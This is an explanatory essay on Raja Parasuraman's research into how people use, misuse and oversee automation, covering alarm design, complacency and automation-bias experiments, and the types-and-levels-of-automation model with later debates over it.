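# Raja Parasuraman on how people use, misuse and oversee automation

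## Parasuraman's background and the 1997 account of use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Raja Parasuraman (1950–2015) was a psychologist who studied what happens when people supervise machines that are usually right. His field, human factors, applies knowledge about people to the design of equipment and work. His main subject within it was automation: a machine carrying out a function that a person previously carried out. What counts as automation changes over time. An autopilot counts, and so does a car's cruise control, but the National Research Council, in *Flight to the Future* (1997), noted that the electric starter motor no longer does, although it replaced a hand crank. (Parasuraman sat on the panel behind that report, which dealt with air traffic control.)

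Engineers keep people beside such machines to notice failures, because nobody can promise that a machine will never fail. Parasuraman spent much of his career studying how well this works and when an airline, a railway or a passenger can rely on a human to catch those failures.

In a *Fellow Profile* for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Parasuraman recalled studying electrical engineering at Imperial College London in the early 1970s and, for his final-year project, building a device that digitized recordings of heart and brain activity. While reading about those signals, he learned that psychologists sometimes used them to measure attention. He moved to Aston University in Birmingham, where he earned a doctorate in 1976 on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a signal that rarely comes. He used signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and instruments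 tell signals from noise, and later applied it to the design of alarms.

Between 1976 and 1980 Parasuraman applied to more than 50 universities and received no offer. He was about to return to engineering when the University of California, Los Angeles, gave him a part-time research post. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher on sabbatical at NASA, visited him there in 1980, and Parasuraman credited their conversations with inspiring much of his early work on automation. That same year Wiener and a colleague, Curry, published a paper questioning the premise that replacing people with automation would make aviation safer. Parasuraman joined the Catholic University of America in Washington in 1982 and moved in 2004 to George Mason University in Virginia, where he worked until his death. George Mason University credits him in its *In Memoriam* with coining "neuroergonomics", the use of brain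 science to study people at work.

### Four ways of dealing with automation

In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley, of the engineering company Honeywell, published *Humans and Automation*, a review in which they distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. The review gave the field much of its vocabulary.

Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Air traffic controllers, for example, had to decide whether to use automatic handoffs, in which a computer passes an aircraft from one controller to the next. Many distrusted the feature at first but accepted it once they saw how much work it saved. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that trust, mental workload and risk, among other factors, influence such decisions. They offered no rule for predicting what an operator will decide, because the factors interact and people differ a great deal.

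Pilots say they turn to automation when they are busy, but in the experiments that the National Research Council reviewed, neither pilots nor other volunteers showed much tendency to switch it on as their task grew harder. One possible reason is that deciding whether an aid is worth using takes effort, which a busy person may not have to spare. Trust is a better guide to whether people will use automation when it is compared with their self-confidence. Lee and Moray found that people running a simulated process plant chose manual control when their confidence in their own skill exceeded their trust in the automation, and chose the automation otherwise. Both trust and self-confidence are feelings, and either can be badly out of line with how well the machine or the person actually performs.

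Misuse means relying on automation more than its performance warrants. A much-cited example is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995. The ship's satellite-based navigation system failed with no conspicuous sign that anything was wrong. The crew on the bridge did not notice because they did not check the other sources of position information, which would have revealed the drift. According to Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, the ship was off course for 24 hours before it ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts.

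Before Eastern Flight 401 crashed in the Florida Everglades, the crew were so occupied with a suspected landing-gear fault that they did not notice the autopilot disengage, although their instruments showed the descent. In a study of pilots' incident reports, researchers found a probable monitoring failure in 77 per cent of the reports where they suspected overreliance. Because the researchers had already selected these reports for suspected overreliance, the figure does not measure how common overreliance is, but it does show that overreliance usually takes the form of a failure to monitor.

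Two terms for these failures recur in the literature:

- Complacency is monitoring automation less than some standard requires, so that its failures are missed or noticed late.
- Automation bias is using a decision aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. It leads to omission errors, where a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and to commission errors, where a person follows automated advice that is wrong.

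Parasuraman and Riley attributed poor monitoring to workload from other tasks, to automation that performs with constant reliability, and to displays that show little of what the automation is doing. Parasuraman's 1993 engine-monitoring experiments had provided laboratory evidence on workload and reliability.

Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would help. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley thought false alarms were the usual cause of disuse. Early ground proximity warning systems, which alert pilots to terrain ahead, gave false alarms that irritated crews and made them distrust the systems. Even so, in countries that required the systems, crashes into terrain fell sharply in the five years after airlines widely installed them in 1975.

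### Abuse, and who answers for a missed failure

Parasuraman and Riley defined abuse as designers and managers automating a function without regard for how this affects human performance. One of their examples was a collision on the Washington Metro, which the National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed in detail in *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996).

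In November 1995 Metro managers, worried about flat spots on train wheels, forbade manual driving except in an emergency. For most of the previous 20 years controllers had routinely let drivers take over in bad weather. The new policy also ended the weekly manual running that kept drivers in practice. On the evening of 6 January 1996 it snowed, and trains began to slide past their platforms. One controller said his superintendent repeatedly refused his requests to allow manual driving. Train T-111 then overran Rockville station by one car. Because its front car was beyond the platform, the train did not receive the command limiting it to 59 miles per hour, and the control system defaulted to 75.

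The driver reported the speed. The controller was also concerned, but later told investigators that he did not feel the situation was an emergency that would let him overrule the policy and "put my job on the line". The train stayed in automatic mode, ran through the last station on the line and struck a parked train, killing the driver.

Two people had noticed that something was wrong. They did not grasp the full danger, because neither knew that the brakes could not stop a train at that speed on slippery rails in the distance available. They knew enough to intervene, but their employer had taught them not to. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause lay with the Metro's management and board of directors. It also found that nobody had checked the results of the policy. Station overruns rose from 14 in the 17 days before the ban to 85 in December, and staff reported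 92 flat spots on wheels in the six weeks after the ban, compared with 82 in the six weeks before. Other factors may have contributed to these increases, as the Board acknowledged, but the numbers should have prompted someone to investigate.

This kind of abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. When designers automate whatever the technology can handle, operators are left with the remaining tasks, and their roles become what Parasuraman and Riley call "by-products of the automation". Much of what remains is monitoring, which people do poorly when the machine is reliable and they have other work, so the design encourages misuse. A designer who installs an alarm without working out how often it will give false alarms encourages disuse.

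If the design made an operator's lapse predictable, "the crew failed to monitor" is only part of the explanation for an accident. Parasuraman and Riley argued that automation moves human error from the operator to the designer rather than eliminating it. Their example was a sensor that detects whether an aircraft's weight is on its wheels and can lock the pilot out when it fails.

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* still bear some of the responsibility, because they had other ways to fix their position and did not use them. The argument also does not show that an operator should always have final authority. The National Research Council observed that "humans are not known for their reliability", and cited the nuclear industry's practice of automating any safety action that must happen within ten minutes of a major event. Parasuraman and Riley still preferred to keep the operator involved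 and in authority, even where a machine could perform the function better, because they thought only a human can bear responsibility for safety.

### Why people ignore accurate alarms

Alarms are the clearest example of how a designer's choice can lead operators to disuse automation, and Parasuraman could analyze them with the mathematics from his doctorate. An alarm system measures something, such as how fast a car is closing on the one in front, and sounds when the measurement passes a threshold. It scores a hit if it sounds when there is a hazard, a miss if it stays silent when there is one, and a false alarm if it sounds when there is none. Some harmless situations produce higher readings than some dangerous ones, so no threshold can eliminate both misses and false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both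 requires a more sensitive detector, meaning one that better separates hazards from harmless situations.

Raising an alarm's threshold can also harm people. To reduce nuisance alarms on the DC-9 airliner, engineers made its wind-shear warning less sensitive while the wing flaps were moving. In 1994, at Charlotte, North Carolina, the warning did not sound when a DC-9 flew into a microburst, a violent downdraught.

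Designers tend to judge an alarm by its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. What the operator experiences is something else, the share of alarms that turn out to be true, and this depends heavily on the base rate: how often the hazard occurs at all. Bayes' rule connects them. If *p* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = (*h* × *p*) / (*h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

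If a hazard has a base rate of 0.001, there will be 100 hazards in 100,000 situations. A detector with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 will sound for 99 of them, and also in 999 of the 99,900 safe situations. Of these 1,098 alarms, 99, or about 9 per cent, are true. A perfect hit rate would add only one more true alarm. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 0.01 to about 0.001.

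Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-Centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Parasuraman and Peter Hancock took the calculation further in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). They imagined a very sensitive detector with its threshold set to give a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of safe situations and a hit in 99.23 per cent of dangerous ones. If danger arises once in 10,000 situations, only 1 alarm in 50 is true. If the designer lowers the threshold to reduce misses, raising the hit rate to 99.9 per cent, only 1 alarm in 286 is true. The driver then gets about seven more warnings per thousand real dangers but more than five times as many false alarms, and may turn the device off long before a true alarm occurs.

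Real base rates can be about that low. The researchers Farber and Paley had used sensors in a New Mexico highway to record more than 35,000 pairs of vehicles, and estimated by simulation that 173 of every million stops by a leading car would end in a crash. Parasuraman and Hancock used this figure as a rough base rate, though they conceded that drivers' evasive action had already affected the data. At that rate, only about two in three alarms would be correct, even from a detector with a hit rate of 99.99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent.

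People respond to these odds. In a laboratory study by Getty and colleagues, volunteers did a tracking task while watching for alerts, and earned bonuses for doing both well. As the share of true alerts fell from 75 to 25 per cent, volunteers reacted steadily more slowly to the true ones.

Parasuraman and Hancock concluded that more than half of all alarms should be true if people are to heed them, and that designers should use such a target and the base rate to set the threshold. Making a larger share of alarms true means missing more hazards. For a detector as sensitive as theirs and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a threshold that makes about four in five alarms true would, by their formulas, miss about 7 in every 100 hazards. Alarms can also be too rare. Farber and Paley pointed out that if a collision warning never sounded falsely, a driver might hear it for the first time just before a crash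 and be slow to react.

Graded alarms ease the dilemma. Parasuraman and Riley took up the idea of a "likelihood alarm" from the psychologist Robert Sorkin and colleagues. Such an alarm indicates how probable the hazard is, so in effect it has two or more thresholds. If the same detector gives an urgent warning at the strict threshold and a mild caution at the laxer one with the 0.5 per cent false-alarm rate, the urgent warning is still right about four times in five. The caution picks up 6 or so of the 7 hazards that the warning misses, though only about 1 caution in 75 is true. The base rate is still low, but most of the false alarms are now cautions, so the urgent warning stays credible. The National Research Council also suggested a cheaper measure, which is to tell operators in advance that false alarms are inevitable when a hazard is rare.

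## The 1993 engine-monitoring experiment and the dispute over complacency

People may stop watching a machine that is usually right. Aviation investigators blamed such complacency for accidents well before anyone had produced it in a laboratory. Earl Wiener defined it in 1981 as a state with "a low index of suspicion". The coding manual for the US system that collects pilots' incident reports described it as self-satisfaction that can rest on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

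Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, describes an early experiment by Thackray and Touchstone that failed to find complacency. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that helped them resolve potential collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, and participants reacted slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Parasuraman and his colleagues Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh thought the participants had stayed alert because they had only one thing to watch. The pilots whose incident reports mentioned complacency had usually been doing several jobs at once.

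### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave people three tasks on a simple flight simulator. Participants tracked a moving target and managed the fuel by hand. An automated routine watched the engines and dealt with malfunctions, but participants had to catch the ones it missed. Forty people took part across two experiments, in 30-minute sessions.

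The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. For some people it stayed at 87.5 per cent and for others at 56.25 per cent. For a third group it switched between the two every ten minutes. These are the levels that Prinzel reports, and they correspond to 14 and 9 malfunctions in every 16. (Parasuraman's own 2010 review gives 88 and 52 per cent. The 52 looks like a slip, since his group used 56.25 per cent again in a 1997 replication.)

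People caught 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people caught nearly all the failures whether or not reliability varied. So they could recognize a failure if they were attending to the engines.

Average reliability cannot explain the result. The varying routine detected about 72 per cent of malfunctions, a rate between those of the two constant routines. The two constant groups did about equally badly, although one group's routine missed 7 malfunctions in 16 and the other's missed only 2. Parasuraman and his colleagues concluded that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. The level still has some effect, because May, Molloy and Parasuraman found in another study that people caught more failures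 when the automation was less reliable, though they still did worse than people who monitored without automation.

### What the follow-up studies ruled out

In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether participants missed the failures simply because they were looking at the tracking task and the engine gauges were off to one side. Even with the gauges in the centre of the screen, detection was still poor when the automation's reliability was constant.

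Another possible explanation was that the volunteers were novices. Parasuraman's group tested pilots on the same simulator, and the results appear in Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, a collection of research papers for the US Navy. Eight pilots caught about 70 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored by hand and about 55 per cent of those the automation missed. Non-pilots caught about 75 and 32 per cent respectively. Expertise therefore seems to have reduced the problem a good deal without removing it, though eight pilots are too few to say by how much. Practice on the task did not remove it either, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and the Berlin psychologist Dietrich Manzey.

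Air traffic controllers had similar trouble in simulations of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots choose their own routes and controllers step in to prevent conflicts. Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that pointed out aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. Eye tracking showed that those who missed it had looked at the radar display less. This was better evidence than a low detection score because it showed where controllers had directed their attention.

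The automation in the 1993 experiment failed far more often than any system an airline would install, so Molloy and Parasuraman ran a version with only one failure. When participants had several tasks to do, only about half noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it late in the session than early. The frequent failures in the original experiment had, if anything, made monitoring easier.

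People's ratings of their own trust only weakly predict how well they monitor, although trust was the obvious explanation for poor monitoring. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman also developed a questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, to measure relevant attitudes in advance. MITRE (2021) describes how they developed and validated the scale, which has 20 items rated from one to five. Prinzel reports only a modest relationship between such scores and poor monitoring.

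### When not checking is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that none of the detection scores proved complacency. Calling someone complacent means saying that they checked too little, so a researcher must first establish how much checking would have been enough.

A person with several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so the best they can do is look at each one as often as its failure rate and importance warrant. A display that almost never shows a fault warrants few looks. Even someone who follows this policy perfectly will miss a failure that occurs while they are looking elsewhere. Watching a reliable machine constantly would also be a mistake, because it takes attention away from tasks that need it more, which in the 1993 experiment were tracking and fuel management. Moray and Inagaki called the ideal pattern of looking "eutactic". An operator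 who looks less often than this is complacent, and one who looks more often is sceptical. To determine whether an operator is complacent, a researcher has to compare how often they look with the ideal, but the 1993 experiment had counted only detections.

A simple rule shows the force of this. If a check always finds the error, it pays only when

chance of failure × loss from an undetected failure > cost of checking

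Suppose an undetected failure costs $5,000 and a check takes $2 of someone's time. If the machine fails once in 1,000 uses, skipping the check costs $5 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If it fails only once in 10,000 uses, skipping costs 50 cents and checking is not worthwhile. The machine will still fail eventually, and whoever skipped the check will look careless, even though skipping it was the cheaper policy. This reasoning justifies skipping far fewer checks where a failure can kill. If the loss is $1 million, a one-in-10,000 chance of failure justifies spending up to $100 on each check.

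The 1993 results only partly fit this account. Checking more often makes sense when a machine's reliability keeps changing, because past performance is then a poor guide. But people whose routine had constant low reliability did no better than those whose routine had constant high reliability, even though they had three and a half times as many failures to find and so much more reason to check. A defender of the participants could answer that they had to work out the reliability for themselves and that nobody had specified how much a missed malfunction mattered. Without that information, no one can calculate how often they should have checked.

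### Measuring the checks themselves

Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that complacency must be judged against a standard, and replied by citing experiments that had one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had asked people to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The readings that could confirm or contradict a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, so the researchers could record every reading each person opened. They had also worked out which readings were necessary to verify each diagnosis. Participants opened fewer readings than necessary, and when the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent followed it.

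That figure is at the low end. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 75 per cent followed the wrong diagnosis in a sister study. In both studies, most people who made the error had not checked properly, while few of those who checked everything made the error. This pattern looked like complacency by Moray and Inagaki's own test.

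Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger version with 56 engineering students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and 42 had one of three aids, which differed in how much of the repair they took over. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the nineteenth wrong. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed that last fault correctly, while 18 of the 42 with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis.

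Only 7 of those 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading at this point than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The researchers called this "looking-but-not-seeing". They doubted that these students had noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, because noticing it would probably have slowed them down too.

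In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what each had shown. They concluded that some people who follow wrong advice have not looked at all of the evidence, some have looked at it without taking it in, and others have taken it in and can report it but follow the aid anyway.

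### Does the standard count the cost of checking?

The researchers defined a full check by the data needed to verify a diagnosis, regardless of the effort involved. They had also explicitly warned participants that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Participants who fell short of the standard therefore checked less than they had been asked to, but this does not establish whether they checked less than was worthwhile.

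A rough calculation suggests that, on time alone, the students in the 2012 experiment did not check too little. A repair took one minute, so suppose that a wrong one wasted two minutes, including a new diagnosis. The aid was wrong once in 19 faults, so accepting every diagnosis unchecked would have lost about 6 seconds per fault on average. Verifying a diagnosis meant opening at least two readings and often three or four, which took 8 to 16 seconds at 4 seconds each. The students still opened more than 90 per cent of the necessary readings, so by this measure they were closer to scepticism than to complacency.

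The students' shortcuts were also sensible. As the session went on, they opened fewer readings that were useful but not necessary, and hardly any fewer of the necessary ones. They completed 98 per cent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 per cent for the hardest, where a check also required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. Even counting everyone who accepted the wrong diagnosis, students who used the aid were right about 98 per cent of the time over all 19 faults, compared with about 91 per cent for those without it.

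Still, in a real life-support system, where a wrong repair could suffocate the crew, a 16-second check is worth the time and the researchers' standard is the right one. The students knew that nobody would suffocate. How far their behaviour carries over to a real control room depends on whether professionals check more when more is at stake. The studies in which controllers and pilots missed failures can't settle this, because they were done in simulators, where no lives were at risk either.

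The 11 students who looked at the information without taking it in are harder to defend as rational, because they didn't even save the time that skipping a check would have saved. Perhaps they kept clicking because they had been told to, while their attention was elsewhere. They would still have passed Moray and Inagaki's test, which compares how often people look with how often they should. So a record of which screens a supervisor opened is weak evidence that the supervisor checked anything.

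The cost rule also changes if a check finds only some errors, because its expected benefit shrinks in proportion. A check that costs $2 and finds half the errors is worth making only when the expected loss from not checking is more than $4.

### The 2010 model

Until the 2010 review, researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. They studied complacency in monitoring tasks like Parasuraman's and automation bias in decision-making, where Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka thought people might be using the computer's advice as a shortcut. In one of their studies, students with an imperfect aid responded to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid responded to 97 per cent of the same events. In another, professional pilots in a simulator shut down an engine after a false fire warning that no other instrument supported, and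 many later remembered supporting indications that had never appeared. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When its advice was wrong, pilots often followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and they did worse than pilots without an aid.

Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, because attention is central to both. Their model runs roughly as follows:

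1. A person has some "complacency potential", a tendency to rely on the automation without checking it. This depends on the person's attitudes and experience, and on how reliable and consistent the automation has been.
2. The situation determines how far this tendency affects behaviour. It matters most when other tasks compete for attention. Fatigue and motivation matter too.
3. The person gives less attention to the information behind the automation's output. They may look at it less often, or look without taking it in. They need not have decided to do so.
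4. Their awareness of the situation declines. As long as the automation is right, nothing bad happens.
5. When it is wrong, they may make an omission error, by failing to act because no alert came, or a commission error, by following the wrong advice.

Outcomes affect how much a person checks later through two feedback loops. Each time someone skips a check and sees nothing go wrong, they have saved effort and become a little more inclined to skip the next one. Some researchers call this "learned carelessness". In the other loop, a failure that the person notices lowers their trust and makes them check more.

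Manzey and colleagues' second experiment supported the expectation that one failure has a stronger effect than one success. But a reliable machine succeeds far more often than it fails, so the first loop, which is driven by successes, operates nearly all the time. It also operates when a failure goes unnoticed, because the person who accepted the error takes it for a success.

The model leaves Moray and Inagaki's question open. A perfectly rational supervisor would also follow its two loops, lowering their estimate of the chance of failure after each success and raising it after a failure. Evidence of complacency would have to show that people lower the estimate too far, which the model cannot do because it doesn't quantify any of its links. It was meant as a heuristic framework for research and design, and it is more useful for suggesting where to intervene than for predicting how many failures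 a given person will miss.

### What improved monitoring

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither instructions nor training prevents automation bias. The 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in 2012 had all received an explicit warning. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation-bias errors as people working alone.

In Bahner and colleagues' studies, people who had seen the aid fail, for example during training, checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned that it could. Seeing failures reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

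Accountability helped under some conditions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them answerable for something else, such as speed, did not reduce errors. Telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

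Parasuraman's own remedy was to give the task back to the person for a while. He published the main study with Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy in 1996, and an earlier report is in Morrison's collection. Eighteen non-pilots did the three tasks from the 1993 experiment in three 30-minute sessions. After 40 minutes, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes and then handed it back to the automation. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to take over. A control group left the automation on throughout.

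All three groups at first caught about 35 per cent of the automation's failures. Afterwards the two groups with a manual period caught about 62 per cent, while the control group did not improve. Pilots also benefited from a manual period, and scheduling one for everyone worked about as well as giving it only to poor performers, so an employer can use the method without measuring anyone's attention.

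The improvement faded over the next half hour. In a further experiment, a second manual period restored it, and the researchers suggested that the interval between manual periods should depend on how many failures an organization is prepared to miss. Switching too often can also worsen performance. In another of the group's experiments, people could turn automatic tracking on whenever they liked, and did so between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes. Those who switched most performed worst, according to the preliminary analysis.

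## The 2000 model of types and levels of automation

Giving an automated task back to a person for ten minutes undoes some of the harm that automation does to monitoring. Designers can also consider much earlier whether to automate the task at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents a method for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Thomas Sheridan was an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on the remote control of machines, and Christopher Wickens was a psychologist who studied attention.

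Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens judged a design mainly by what the job would be like for the person left supervising the machine. Designers before them had mostly automated whatever the technology allowed, or had consulted lists of what people and machines each do better. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up the best-known list in 1951. Neither approach addresses the supervisor's job.

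### Four types and ten levels

They sorted automation into four types, which follow roughly the order in which a person deals with a problem:

- acquiring information, such as sensing, filtering and highlighting data;
- analysing information, such as combining readings or predicting what will happen next;
- selecting a decision or action;
- carrying the action out.

Each type can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For decisions, the authors used a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had devised in 1978 for robots working under the sea:

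1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
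9. It acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person is distracted. Suppose one in 100 of the computer's suggestions is wrong, and a busy operator fails to look at one in five. At level 5 the unread suggestions wait for approval, so the operator's inattention causes delay. At level 6 the computer carries them out, and about one action in 500 is a mistake that nobody has checked. From level 7 upwards, the person can only correct mistakes after the computer has acted.

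An air traffic control system can combine several levels of automation. Suppose two airliners are converging at the same altitude. Radar and the aircraft's transponders supply their positions, so the acquisition of information is almost fully automatic. A program projects both flight paths and warns that the aircraft will pass too close, so analysis is also highly automated. The program then suggests turning one aircraft to the right, which the controller can reject, so the decision is at level 4. The controller gives the instruction by radio, so the action is manual. If engineers later add a data link that transmits the instruction when the controller presses a key, they raise only the level of the action.

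### Choosing a type and a level

The design procedure starts with a provisional choice. The designer picks a function, identifies its type and proposes a level, then asks what this would do to the person in four respects:

- Mental workload should fall, but it can rise if the automation is awkward to start or needs a lot of data entry.
- Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in a system and what will happen next, can suffer because people notice changes less well when something else makes them.
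- Complacency becomes a danger when the automation is reliable but imperfect.
- Skill fades when people stop using it, and they may need it when the automation fails.

If a level does badly on these criteria, the designer revises it. The designer then applies a second set of criteria, mainly how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong outcome would be, and revises again. For the two airliners, a designer might first consider letting the computer send its own instructions unless the controller vetoes them. This would save work, but the controller might lose track of which aircraft had turned, and a wrong turn could cause a collision. The designer would then go back and test level 4.

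The procedure has no formula for weighing one criterion against another, so two competent designers could disagree about how much loss of skill a lighter workload justifies and choose different levels of automation.

Parasuraman and his co-authors were willing to automate the handling of information to a high level if the automation was reliable, and to automate decisions where little could go wrong. For high-risk decisions they advised stopping at level 4, where the computer suggests an action but does not carry it out. Someone who has to choose an action must think about the situation and may notice that the computer's information about it is wrong, but a recommendation lets them skip that thinking. They made an exception for emergencies that leave no time for a human response, such as a reactor fault that requires an immediate shutdown.

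Automating information can still be dangerous, however. The satellite navigation on the *Royal Majesty* only supplied a position, but its failure still led to the ship running aground. If a sensor misses an aircraft, a controller with no other source of data sees no sign on the screen that anything is wrong. The case for automating information is stronger when people can still inspect the raw data.

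### When the advice is wrong

Parasuraman tested the distinction between automating information and automating decisions with Ericka Rovira and Kathleen McGarry in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people played a military commander who had to choose quickly which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit to send. One aid organized the relevant information. Three others recommended what to do, in varying detail. The aids were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

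Correct advice made people faster, but decision accuracy fell from 89 per cent without an aid to 70 per cent when the aid was wrong. With the more reliable aids, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information, as the 2000 model would predict. With the less reliable aids, both did harm.

A drop from 89 to 70 per cent can cancel much of an aid's benefit. If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, its users have to decide correctly in nearly 94 per cent of the cases where it is right to match the accuracy of people working alone. Whether the extra speed justifies the aid depends on how much harm a wrong attack would do.

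In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared two or more degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or took over a later stage, so selecting an action counted as more automation than analysing information. They expected a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance while it works but makes things worse when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder.

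Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by results, and measured how well the rankings agreed. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for exactly opposite orders. The averages were:

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
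|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages were in the expected direction. The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments where the automation crossed from analysing information to selecting actions, with averages of 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they might have to take over.

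The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. The ranking method also treated every difference short of statistical significance as a tie, so Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers counted as showing no effect, although the controllers had tended to miss the conflicts that their aid missed.

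The breakdowns in the second row were complete, and people had to do the task by hand afterwards, which tests whether someone can take over from a machine that has stopped. Noticing that a running machine is wrong is a different ability. The researchers counted failures to notice under situation awareness, along with questionnaires and quizzes about the state of the system. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

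### The test in a nuclear control room

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the results would carry over to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they looked at the other four experiments. Normal performance improved as expected in only one, and it got worse in another. None of the three that measured situation awareness showed a loss.

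They also reanalysed older experiments from nuclear plant simulators. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes one in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. Most of the participants were engineers who worked alone, so this was still not a test of real crews.

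*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a second experiment, which used licensed crews in a full-scale simulator. Eight crews worked through plant procedures with a computerized system set at four degrees of automation, one of them manual. During a test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. The crews had to close a second valve to block it, and had to deal with the fault again when later disturbances set off the relief system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, but there was no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

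Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the failure was in the plant rather than the automation. The valve broke, but the procedure system gave no wrong advice, and an aid that keeps working could well help people deal with a broken valve. They also criticized the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators after each scenario how important various plant readings had been. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews might have been too few to reveal a difference, and the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure. The operators reported more trouble staying "in the loop" as automation increased.

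Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To answer the objection about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis a 94 per cent chance of detecting the effect they sought. They still found no effect on response time or task performance. They have also pointed out that the stuck valve stopped the automated procedure, so from the operators' point of view the automation had failed.

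The larger dataset largely answers the complaint about sample size, but the objection about what failed is harder to answer. An automated procedure that halts makes its failure obvious, and the crews never had to notice that the system was presenting wrong instructions as correct. The experiment is good evidence that automating procedures need not make professionals worse at handling a fault in the plant, but it provides little evidence about whether they would catch bad advice. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of professionals in realistic settings, and they regard whether it applies to such settings as an open question.

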